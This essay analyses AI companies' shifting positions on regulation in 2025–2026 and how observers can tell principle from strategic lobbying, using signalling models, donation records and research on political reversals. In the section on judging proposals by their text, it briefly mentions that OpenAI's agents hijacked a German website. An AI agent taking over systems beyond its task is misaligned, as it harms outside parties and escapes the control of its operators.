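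In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argued that rivalry with China had become the standard case against regulating AI. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country should give up safety oversight now because winning the race matters more. When one country hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too, and all of them end up less safe.

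Abiri identifies three assumptions behind this belief and rejects them all. The first is that a head start lasts. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation. He thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that a country that wins the race without safeguards will be more secure. He argues that such a country would instead spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might build systems nobody can control.

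A supporter of the race could use his first answer to argue that American rules alone won't keep a dangerous ability out of the world if Chinese laboratories can match an American model within months. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with China as well, but it doesn't support the claim that moving a few months faster gives a lasting advantage.

The China argument is older than the 2025 consultation. Abiri cites Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance, in which he warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. Abiri sees something similar in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. The change of government in Washington made this existing argument the one that every company had to use.

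Abiri is less convincing when he treats the companies' submissions as a shared plea for less regulation. He quotes Anthropic asking for the removal of "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and comes from a passage about helping the government buy and use AI, so Anthropic was not asking for looser rules for developers.

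The companies cited China to support conflicting requests. OpenAI cited it in asking for relief from state laws, Meta in asking for no limits on exporting open models, and Anthropic in asking for tighter limits on exporting chips and some model weights. Each request suited the company's own business. Because the China argument can support both looser and tighter export controls, it does little to explain why a company chose one over the other, and its use mostly shows what companies thought the White House wanted to hear.

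### June 2026: the industry asks for rules

Fifteen months later, the government changed its approach. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Trump asks companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release |
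| June 12 | The government bars foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends both the next day |
| June 26 | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5, while OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners the government has approved |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions on both Anthropic models |

At the end of the month, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) pointed out the irony that the industry had donated heavily to elect Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted a "formal process" instead of one-off licences, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond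 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Both articles rely on the same Politico story, and most of the executives in it are anonymous. The executives who complained in June may not be the ones who donated in 2024. The public record is probably also incomplete, because industry representatives said they were afraid that pressing the White House would lead to more export controls.

An executive could have wanted less regulation in 2025 and more in 2026 without any change in preferences. Suppose Tern's chief executive likes having no federal rules best, clear rules second and unpredictable orders least. In 2025 the choice is between no rules and clear rules, so the executive opposes a bill that would set clear rules. In June 2026 the choice is between clear rules and unpredictable orders, so the executive supports it. Tern has reversed its position because the alternative to clear rules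 got worse. Adaptation and self-interest both explain this reversal well.

But the restrictions can't explain the most important changes of that month, because those came first. OpenAI published its plan for binding federal duties on June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic's models, and Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models on June 10. The companies might have expected restrictions, since Trump signed his executive order after weeks of debate. According to Chatham House, the White House had reportedly planned a 90-day testing period and shortened it to 30 days after lobbying. That is hard to reconcile with an industry that simply wanted more oversight, though Chatham House does not name the companies that lobbied.

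Mythos makes learning and adaptation especially hard to separate, because the model gave companies new evidence about what AI could do and alarmed the government at the same time. A company that asked for regulation in June could have been responding to the model, to officials' fear of it, or to both. In August, Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to override all state regulation with no apparent federal alternative. Such a fast shift across rival companies suggests a common cause, but we can't tell from the shift alone what that cause was.

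The attack on Hugging Face in late July is a cleaner test because no election or change of government coincided with it. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. By August 21, no other major AI company had asked for changes to that law, and Zuckerberg had spent the month arguing for wider access to powerful models.

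If the incident had taught the whole industry that the law was too weak, more companies should have said so. OpenAI did know more than its rivals about what had gone wrong, so it could have learned more. It also had more reason to repair its reputation. The pause in training is better evidence that OpenAI learned something than the letter to California is, because the pause slowed OpenAI's own work.

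### Different departments, different messages

Decoupling explains some contradictions in this record that look like reversals, though it explains less of the record than one might expect. In March 2025, OpenAI's policy team asked for relief from state rules on frontier safety. The next month, the company issued its warning about novices and biological threats. The company need not have changed its position in between, because different staff were writing for different readers. The contrast is only partial, because the March submission also asked for government help with biological and cyber risks, though as a service to American companies.

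The similar wording across companies also fits this explanation. OpenAI and Google both warned of a "patchwork" of state laws in documents dated March 13, 2025. But Anthropic's submission cited its own safety tests, including signs that its latest model was getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, so its policy staff had read their colleagues' work. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a better example of decoupling if, as Amodei says, he never read it.

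This explanation makes little difference to a legislator. A company's safety researchers may be entirely sincere, but its policy staff write the request that Congress receives.

### Does capture theory fit AI?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and other universities, is the most detailed attempt to apply capture theory to AI. It lists 27 ways companies gain influence over their regulators and sorts them into five groups.

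| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicts of interest | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in AI companies |
| Market influence | Enlisting small companies to oppose a rule, setting standards through a monopoly |
| Evading the law | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
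| Influence on knowledge and debate | Funding research, playing down harms, ethics washing |

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection their own experts had gathered and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances, though 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest were also among the most frequent.

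The Reuters articles from early 2025 averaged about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods. This fits a change of tone after Trump returned to office, but the sample for those months was only 33 articles and reflects what Reuters chose to cover.

Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. With so little initial agreement, another team might get quite different counts. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

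The study also cannot test capture against the other explanations, because its codes record what companies do and say but not whether they had learned anything. An executive who has studied the evidence and concluded that a rule would slow innovation gets the same label as one who recites a slogan. The paper quotes a stricter definition, under which an agency is captured when it consistently adopts the policies favoured by the companies it regulates. By that standard, a request is only an attempt at capture. In June 2026, the Trump administration suddenly restricted the best models of two leading companies, so it does not look captured by either of them.

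David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, has made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. Kahn reported in August 2026 that Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks said a regulator would handicap the US against China and would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues.

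Amodei replied that equating regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world". He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, citing the revenue threshold in SB 53 and Anthropic's proposed testing, which would be more demanding for the most capable models. He argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the best models need enormous computing power. He added that fair institutions could limit this concentration of power, much as formal courts protect the weak better than mob justice does.

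Kahn's point about exemptions answers the simplest version of the charge well. In 2018, according to Reason, Zuckerberg told Congress that more rules would be easier for a company like Facebook to follow than for a new competitor. A revenue threshold removes that advantage, at least until the competitor grows. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

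Amodei goes too far when he says that slowing the leading models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". Each company in an expensive race might welcome a rule that slowed all of them equally, because it could spend less without falling behind the others. This is the kind of benefit that Stigler argued industries seek from the state. But Amodei's version would let challengers catch up, which a cartel tries to prevent.

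Capture theory fits preemption better than it fits testing. The three state frontier laws already exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties, so a federal law that overrides them would mainly relieve the largest companies. Preemption is also the request that OpenAI kept making as its justifications changed.

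## How can an observer tell principle from strategic advocacy?

An observer can seldom prove that a company is acting on principle, but the best evidence is a request that the company would probably not make unless it believed what it says. General praise for safety is poor evidence, because a company interested only in profit would praise safety too. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their models help identify which parts of a company's record deserve the most weight.

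### How much can words alone convey?

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information when the speaker and listener want different things, and that the amount depends on how far apart their aims are.

Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, works through the simplest case. We can apply it to Tern, the invented AI company, by placing possible AI laws on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the most lenient. The best law for the public is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Tern knows where it lies, but the legislator who wants to pass it does not. Tern wants a law 0.1 more lenient, and this gap is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the law that passes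 and the law it wants.

If the legislator believed any number Tern gave, Tern would add 0.1 to the true one. The legislator knows this, so Tern can't credibly give a precise figure. It can credibly send at most two messages, "strict" when the best law lies below 0.3 and "lenient" when it lies above.

A legislator who hears "strict" chooses 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "lenient" chooses 0.65, the middle of the upper range. If the best law is at exactly 0.3, Tern wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from both choices, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Tern does better by saying "strict" when the best law is below 0.3 and "lenient" when it is above, so self-interest leads it to tell roughly the truth.

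The line between the two messages is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, so Tern would say "lenient" whatever it knew. At that bias or above, its message carries no information. A smaller bias allows more precision, with three possible messages at a bias of 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

At a bias of 0.1, the two messages at best cut the legislator's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. But Dean (2017) points out in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that "babbling", where the speaker chooses messages at random and the listener ignores them, is always possible as well.

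In the example, "strict" is the more informative message because it narrows the answer to less than a third of the scale, while "lenient" leaves 70% of it open. This is one reason to give more weight to a company that speaks against its own interest. But the model assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias, and people disagree about which way AI companies are biased. David Sacks thinks Anthropic's interests push it towards rules that are too strict, while Hashim thinks they push it towards rules that are too weak. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's calls for regulation are the statements to discount.

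### When does a cost make a statement believable?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how people can show what they are like when saying so isn't enough. Employers can't see how able a job applicant is. Suppose they pay graduates $200,000 more over a career, and that a degree costs an able student $120,000 in fees and effort and a less able one $250,000. Only the able students will enrol, so the degree identifies them even if it teaches them nothing.

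The degree works as a signal because it costs the two kinds of student different amounts. If it cost everyone $120,000, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing. People often overlook this when they conclude that a company must be sincere because it has spent a lot of money or given up some revenue. A costly signal has to be too expensive for a company that does not hold the professed aim, even after counting what it would get in return.

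By this standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence of principle. It was expensive, but a company that cared only about avoiding another scandal would have accepted much the same cost.

### Putting numbers on a request

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far a request should change an observer's mind:

odds of principle after = odds before × (chance that a principled company makes the request ÷ chance that a strategic company makes it)

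Suppose an observer starts at even odds, a probability of 0.5 that Tern is principled. The chances below are invented.

| What Tern does | Chance if principled | Chance if strategic | Belief that Tern is principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a single national rulebook | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Asks for a rule that would delay its own next model but not its rivals' | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Does not ask for that rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

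The first request is very weak evidence of principle because nearly every company would make it, whether principled or strategic. The second is much stronger evidence because, although only half of principled companies would make it, far fewer strategic ones would. The other half of principled companies might think the rule unwise, so not making the second request is only moderate evidence that Tern is strategic.

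The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting estimate. A sceptic who gives Tern only a 10% chance of being principled should move to 36% after the second request, and can still reasonably think the company is probably strategic. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore disagree about the company even if they agree completely on what a request shows.

Repeated requests add less evidence than they seem to. Ten requests of the first kind would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.76 if they were independent, but ten letters from the same policy team are not, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

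Observers can estimate these chances roughly by looking at what companies that never claimed the principle ask for. IBM, Uber and JPMorgan Chase all asked for preemption in 2025, so a company with purely commercial aims is quite likely to ask for it. A request that no such company has made is more informative. The comparison is imperfect because Uber doesn't train frontier models and would gain different things from an AI law.

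The seven practical tests that follow are all ways of asking whether a strategic company would have done the same thing.

### Does the request cost the company more than its rivals?

By July 2026 the heads of three leading companies had each proposed some form of outside oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman wanted an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

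Amodei's plan would burden a developer the most, since it could stop a product from going on sale, but it would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as to Anthropic. None of the three proposals would place a burden on its author that the other two companies would escape.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day. OpenAI said that it held similar principles, so the two companies' stated views may have differed less than the Pentagon's treatment of them. Still, Anthropic suffered a penalty that its main rival did not, and a company interested only in sales would have been much less likely to risk it.

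The refusal may also have pleased customers and employees, which would have offset some of what Anthropic lost by it. It shows only that Anthropic was serious about surveillance and weapons, and a company that holds firm on those subjects could still compromise on audits.

This test is unfair to companies that already behave well. A restaurant with a clean kitchen loses nothing when the city introduces inspections, and its owner may support them on principle. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the grounds that the bill would formalise what it and others already did. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, so the endorsement is weak evidence of principle, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

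### Did the request hold when politics turned?

The companies' responses to the change of government in January 2025 revealed the differences between them more clearly than anything they had said before it. By May 2025 OpenAI opposed the licences it had proposed in 2023, while Anthropic had changed its vocabulary but not its main requests. In July 2026 Anthropic was still calling for tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in its announcement of a political donation (Anthropic, 2026).

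A company's persistence with a policy request is good evidence of principle only when the request works against its own interests. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a strategic company in its position would have kept asking for them too. Its continued support for mandatory testing is better evidence, though in March 2025 it made that request conditional and worded it mildly.

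A company that never changes its requests may be ignoring the evidence. If frontier models had turned out to be harmless, we would want a principled company to stop asking for licences. So an observer has to look at what else changed, such as models becoming more capable in the years when OpenAI stopped supporting licensing.

Observers can next run this test in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Companies will then find it easier to ask for strict rules and harder to ask for broad preemption. Those that start asking for strict rules only after the November election deserve less credit than those that asked while the request was unwelcome.

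### Do private drafts match public words?

A company has less reason to perform for the public in a document it doesn't expect the public to read, so such documents are a better test of its principles. Anthropic did poorly on this test because its leaked draft bill omitted the government supervision of evaluators that Amodei had called for four months earlier.

The main weakness is that a leak exposes one company at a time. Nobody has published a draft bill from OpenAI, Google or Meta, and their private requests may be better or worse than Anthropic's. An observer who trusts Anthropic less because of the draft, but trusts the others as much as before, is partly rewarding them for secrecy. The observer could reasonably become a little more sceptical of all of them, because the one company whose draft we have seen had the strongest reputation for caution.

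Drafts are also opening offers to legislators, which don't always reflect what a company wants. But a congressional office doesn't need a leak to see them. It can compare the text a company provides with the company's published proposals and ask about every difference during the meeting.

### Is the request specific enough to fail?

A request is specific enough to test if a bill could clearly grant or deny it. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the federal testing centre's role was "not to approve or block deployments". That position is clear enough that if OpenAI later backs a law letting the government block a release, observers will be able to tell that its position has changed.

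In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". Almost any law would fit that description, even one with no enforcement, so nothing OpenAI does later could contradict his statement.

Anthropic has also been vague. In its July announcement, it said that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. "Ultimately" could mean as a last resort, which would agree with Amodei's June essay, or in several years' time, which would be a much weaker position.

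Vagueness is sometimes honest, as when a company doesn't know what form a danger will take, which Amodei said was true in 2023. The company should then say so. A long, precise proposal can also mislead, because readers may miss an exemption on its sixth page. Checking how precise a company's words are shows whether we will be able to hold it to them later, but is weaker evidence of why it chose them.

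### Did the company say beforehand what would change its mind?

Companies that reverse a position usually say that the facts have changed. This is more believable if they named the relevant facts in advance.

Anthropic came close to saying in advance what evidence would change its position in a March 2025 submission, which tied mandatory testing to evidence of critical risks to national security. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It asked for mandatory testing in June, and in its July announcement it wrote that transparency alone was now "insufficient". Someone who had read the 2025 submission could have predicted this request from the April evidence. That supports Anthropic's claim to have learned something, and it makes the change look less like a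 response to the restrictions on its models, which came after the request.

OpenAI did not warn that its position on licensing might change. Altman told the Senate in 2023 what kind of model would need a licence, but not what would persuade him that licences were a mistake. When he later rejected government approval before release, observers had no previously stated conditions to check the change against.

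The weakness of Anthropic's condition is that Anthropic decided when it had been met. The submission did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and the crucial evidence came from the company's own model. A condition deserves more trust if outsiders can check it. OpenAI's test for releasing GPT-2 in full came closer to meeting that standard, because other people could also look for signs of misuse.

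A company can also name a condition and abandon it as the time approaches, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Where does the money go?

Political donations are useful evidence because they cost the donor money, and federal filings often record who gave. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First supports stronger safeguards, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

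Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Four people gave $75 million of it: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network announced a total of more than $140 million, including its affiliated groups.

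| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |

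Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to three super PACs, in two equal parts in February and July 2026. The money was for public education and policy work, and Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using it to influence the election of any candidate, but many people mistook the gifts for campaign spending against Leading the Future.

The public learned late that Anthropic's first gift could not be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that several prominent news organisations had assumed the gift would pay for campaign advertisements, and that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought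 the ambiguity had probably helped Public First, which looked like a well-funded opponent without having to spend the money. Anthropic stated the restriction openly when it announced the second gift.

The restriction is also looser than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell viewers how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

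On Anthropic's side, the money that could go to campaigns came from individuals. Amodei gave $1 million in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

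The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side won a clear victory.

This spending fits poorly with OpenAI's policy proposals. On June 2, the company named the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for a federal law. Later that month, a network that its president had helped to fund was paying to defeat one of the act's authors. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI does not appear among the network's top donors, so this isn't a contradiction within the company's official record. But a legislator judging how much OpenAI's leaders support the RAISE Act would be right to consider the spending.

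Brockman later told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the subject "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and attributes the decision to pressure from employees. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Brockman had changed his mind about regulation, and better evidence that OpenAI's staff objected to how the money was being used.

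Donations are better evidence of what donors want than of why they want it. An investor in AI companies would pay for light regulation whether or not he believed it was good for the country. Anthropic would gain from rules that it already meets and its rivals do not. The size of a gift is not much help either, since Anthropic's $40 million equals about 0.05% of what it raised from selling shares in November.

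The super PACs' advertisements contain little about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The choice of races may not help an observer either. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A donor who backs a candidate certain to win may want the candidate's goodwill more than any particular law.

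Industry-wide totals can also mislead. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors and called it an open effort to elect candidates who would advance their policies. It named Anthropic among the givers, although Anthropic's corporate gifts can't be spent to elect candidates. It also treated two groups of donors as one campaign, even though they spent much of the year trying to defeat each other.

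### What do departing staff say?

Employees see things that outsiders don't, and those who resign give up a salary to speak freely. Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew particular attention.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

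Robinson's departure is the more useful evidence about OpenAI's self-description. He had been responsible for the documents in which the company tells the public how safe its models are, so he was well placed to compare them with what happened inside. But "broken" is a general word. If he had named a test result that a particular report left out, others could have checked the claim, and OpenAI would have had to give a specific answer.

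Coxon knew Anthropic from the inside, so his criticism of it carries more authority than his criticism of OpenAI. But his warning about extinction did not reveal a view that Anthropic was hiding. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The two men seem to have agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about whether a responsible person could keep working at the company.

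Even a well-run company with thousands of employees will have some who leave unhappy. One critical resignation is therefore likely whether the company is principled or strategic, so it should change an observer's belief only slightly. A run of resignations from one team would be harder to attribute to ordinary turnover, particularly if the people leaving made the same factual claim.

Insiders' public statements can also mislead because of who makes them. Employees who leave happy rarely say so publicly, and current employees have a salary and shares to protect. Former employees may have quarrelled with a manager or accepted a job with a rival. Brockman's retreat suggests that an observer should also watch current staff, who can sometimes change what a company's leaders do without anyone resigning.

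### What if one rule serves both safety and the company?

Each of these tests relies on principle and self-interest sometimes leading a company to different positions, but for large AI companies they often lead to the same one. A company that fears a catastrophe would want compulsory testing of frontier models, and so would a company that can afford the tests and hopes its competitors can't. If both would request testing with a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and repeated requests won't change the observer's estimate of which kind of company is making them.

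In the "Baptists and bootleggers" problem, one group supports a rule on moral grounds and another because it profits. Here both motives exist inside one company and perhaps inside one person. Amodei can be afraid of AI, want Anthropic to win, and not know for certain which motive led him to a particular clause. In that case, "principled" and "strategic" are not competing explanations, because both are true.

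Investors make principled requests and self-interested ones overlap more. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and investors will not keep funding a company that lobbies for policies that would ruin it. Even a sincere chief executive therefore chooses among requests that the business can survive, so observers see only requests that look at least compatible with self-interest.

The tests also become less useful once companies know about them. If legislators begin to trust companies that make expensive gestures, a company with no principles has good reason to make one too. The news coverage of Anthropic's first gift shows how this might work. Whether or not it intended to, the company gained a reputation for taking on Leading the Future, at a price it could easily afford.

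All this makes it nearly impossible to judge a company's motives in general, but an observer can still judge particular cases where its interests conflicted with its principles. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's retreat from licensing, just when the new government disliked the idea, is evidence that it had not been deeply committed to licences. Neither case helps much in judging the next request either company makes.

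### Can a proposal be judged on its text alone?

One reply is that motives don't matter. A legislator has to decide whether a law would work, and a selfish company can write a good clause. The critics of Anthropic's draft didn't need to know the motive behind it to see that evaluators would certify themselves, and Khan found the gaps in OpenAI's blueprint without guessing at the company's intentions.

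This reply is right for most purposes. It is fairer than guessing at motives, and it directs attention to things a committee can change. Sacks and Amodei could argue about regulatory capture for years, but a committee can read a law to find out whether it exempts small developers.

But the merits of a text often depend on facts that only the company knows. The definition of a serious incident that OpenAI proposed to California in August 2026 looks sensible on its own. A legislator who didn't know that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website had no particular reason to ask whether the definition should cover that too. To trust the wording, the legislator had to trust the company's account of what could go wrong, which brings back the problem of cheap talk.

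Reading a proposal closely also does not reveal which alternatives the company rejected. A bill can be better than no bill and still displace a stronger one that might have passed, because Congress has limited time and a draft from a respected company tends to shape what legislators discuss. How hard they should push for more depends on whether the company was aiming for the strongest law that could pass or the weakest that would satisfy the public.

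Finally, no law covers everything. Under OpenAI's blueprint, if federal evaluators found something alarming in a model, the developer would still decide what to do, and the public's safety would depend on what kind of company the developer was.

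## What do reversals do to public trust?

People tend to think less of a politician who reverses a position, though a good explanation can undo much of that effect. The evidence about companies is more limited, but it suggests that they look worst when they advertise a value and later act against it. Polls from autumn 2026 show that few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, but they don't show that reversals are the reason.

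### What a reversal costs a politician

The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling told Americans where two candidates stood, now and in the past, on abortion and on taxes for the wealthy, then asked them to choose between the two. Consistent candidates beat inconsistent ones by 57% to 43% on average, according to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, which covered a talk by Van Houweling.

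Voters also doubted the new position. If a candidate had always favoured higher taxes on the rich, 84% believed the candidate would try to raise them. If the candidate had previously wanted to cut those taxes, only 54% believed this, and 36% expected no change. A legislator could reasonably have similar doubts about OpenAI, which asked for binding federal rules in 2026 after asking for voluntary ones in 2025.

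Candidates still gained support by moving to the popular side, but less than they would have if voters had looked only at current positions. In the same research, 63% of people wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and 7% wanted lower ones. A candidate who switched to the majority view while the opponent stayed put gained about 15 points, compared with the 43 predicted by counting how many people agreed with each candidate.

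Critics who point out a reversal can help the politician. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, surveyed 2,694 people about a politician's stance on asylum seekers. Changing it after the campaign made the politician less popular. But when people also read that voters had criticised the change, favourability was 3.6 points higher than when they read about the change alone. Media criticism raised it by 3.8 points, as LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022) reported, and activist criticism by 2.1, which could have been chance. People might not extend that sympathy to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the campaigners who signed November's statement against Anthropic can't assume their criticism hurt it.

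### Explaining a change and denying one

Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, tested whether politicians lose less support when they explain a change of position. In the first of two experiments, 1,550 American adults read about a candidate's position on an immigration bill. Switching without an explanation lowered the candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to the 38th. An explanation that appealed to fairness halved the loss, while one that weighed the bill's good and bad effects barely reduced it.

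In the second experiment, 1,078 participants recruited online read about a member of Congress and a patent bill. Some read nothing about the member's record on the bill, and their ratings served as the baseline.

| What people read | Rating compared with the baseline, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Changed position, no explanation | −0.40 |
| Accused of changing, but cleared by fact-checkers | −0.28 |
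| Changed position, citing personal conscience | −0.15 |
| Changed position, citing new information | −0.04 |

The politician who changed position and cited new information did better than the one who was falsely accused of changing. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but the false accusation clearly did damage. A company that denies a reversal can therefore expect to lose some trust even if the denial is true.

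Citing new information worked, even though people who read that explanation still thought political motives, such as winning re-election, mattered more than the politician's own policy views. This should worry anyone who hopes public opinion will sort honest companies from dishonest ones, because any company can say it has learned something. But participants heard only the politician's side, whereas critics usually respond to an AI company's explanation within hours.

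Explanations can also fail. In late 2022, 3,127 Germans read about invented parties that had changed sides on vaccinating children against Covid-19 and on phasing out nuclear power. On vaccination, switching lowered a party's rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale of how likely people were to vote for it, and it made little difference whether the party switched because of new scientific evidence or to join the government. On nuclear power, respondents did excuse a switch prompted by a crisis. People with high trust in politics were much more forgiving whatever the reason, which puts an industry that starts with very little trust at a disadvantage.

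### Why hypocrisy looks worse than the conduct itself

A company that denies a change may also look hypocritical. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argued that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. Someone who condemns a bad act seems to promise never to do it, and the researchers found that condemnation is more convincing than saying "I don't do that". They ran five studies, including one online with 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

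Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own behaviour. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted doing it themselves. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jillian Jordan, the lead researcher, saying that participants thought these people no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to something unrelated didn't help. If companies are judged the same way, Anthropic's disclosure that it once finished its safety tests three days late would earn it little forgiveness for dropping its promise to pause.

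The theory also suggests that Lehane should have mentioned OpenAI's August 2025 letter when he wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53. If he had explained why OpenAI's view had changed, he would have given up credit the company hadn't earned, and critics would have had nothing to expose.

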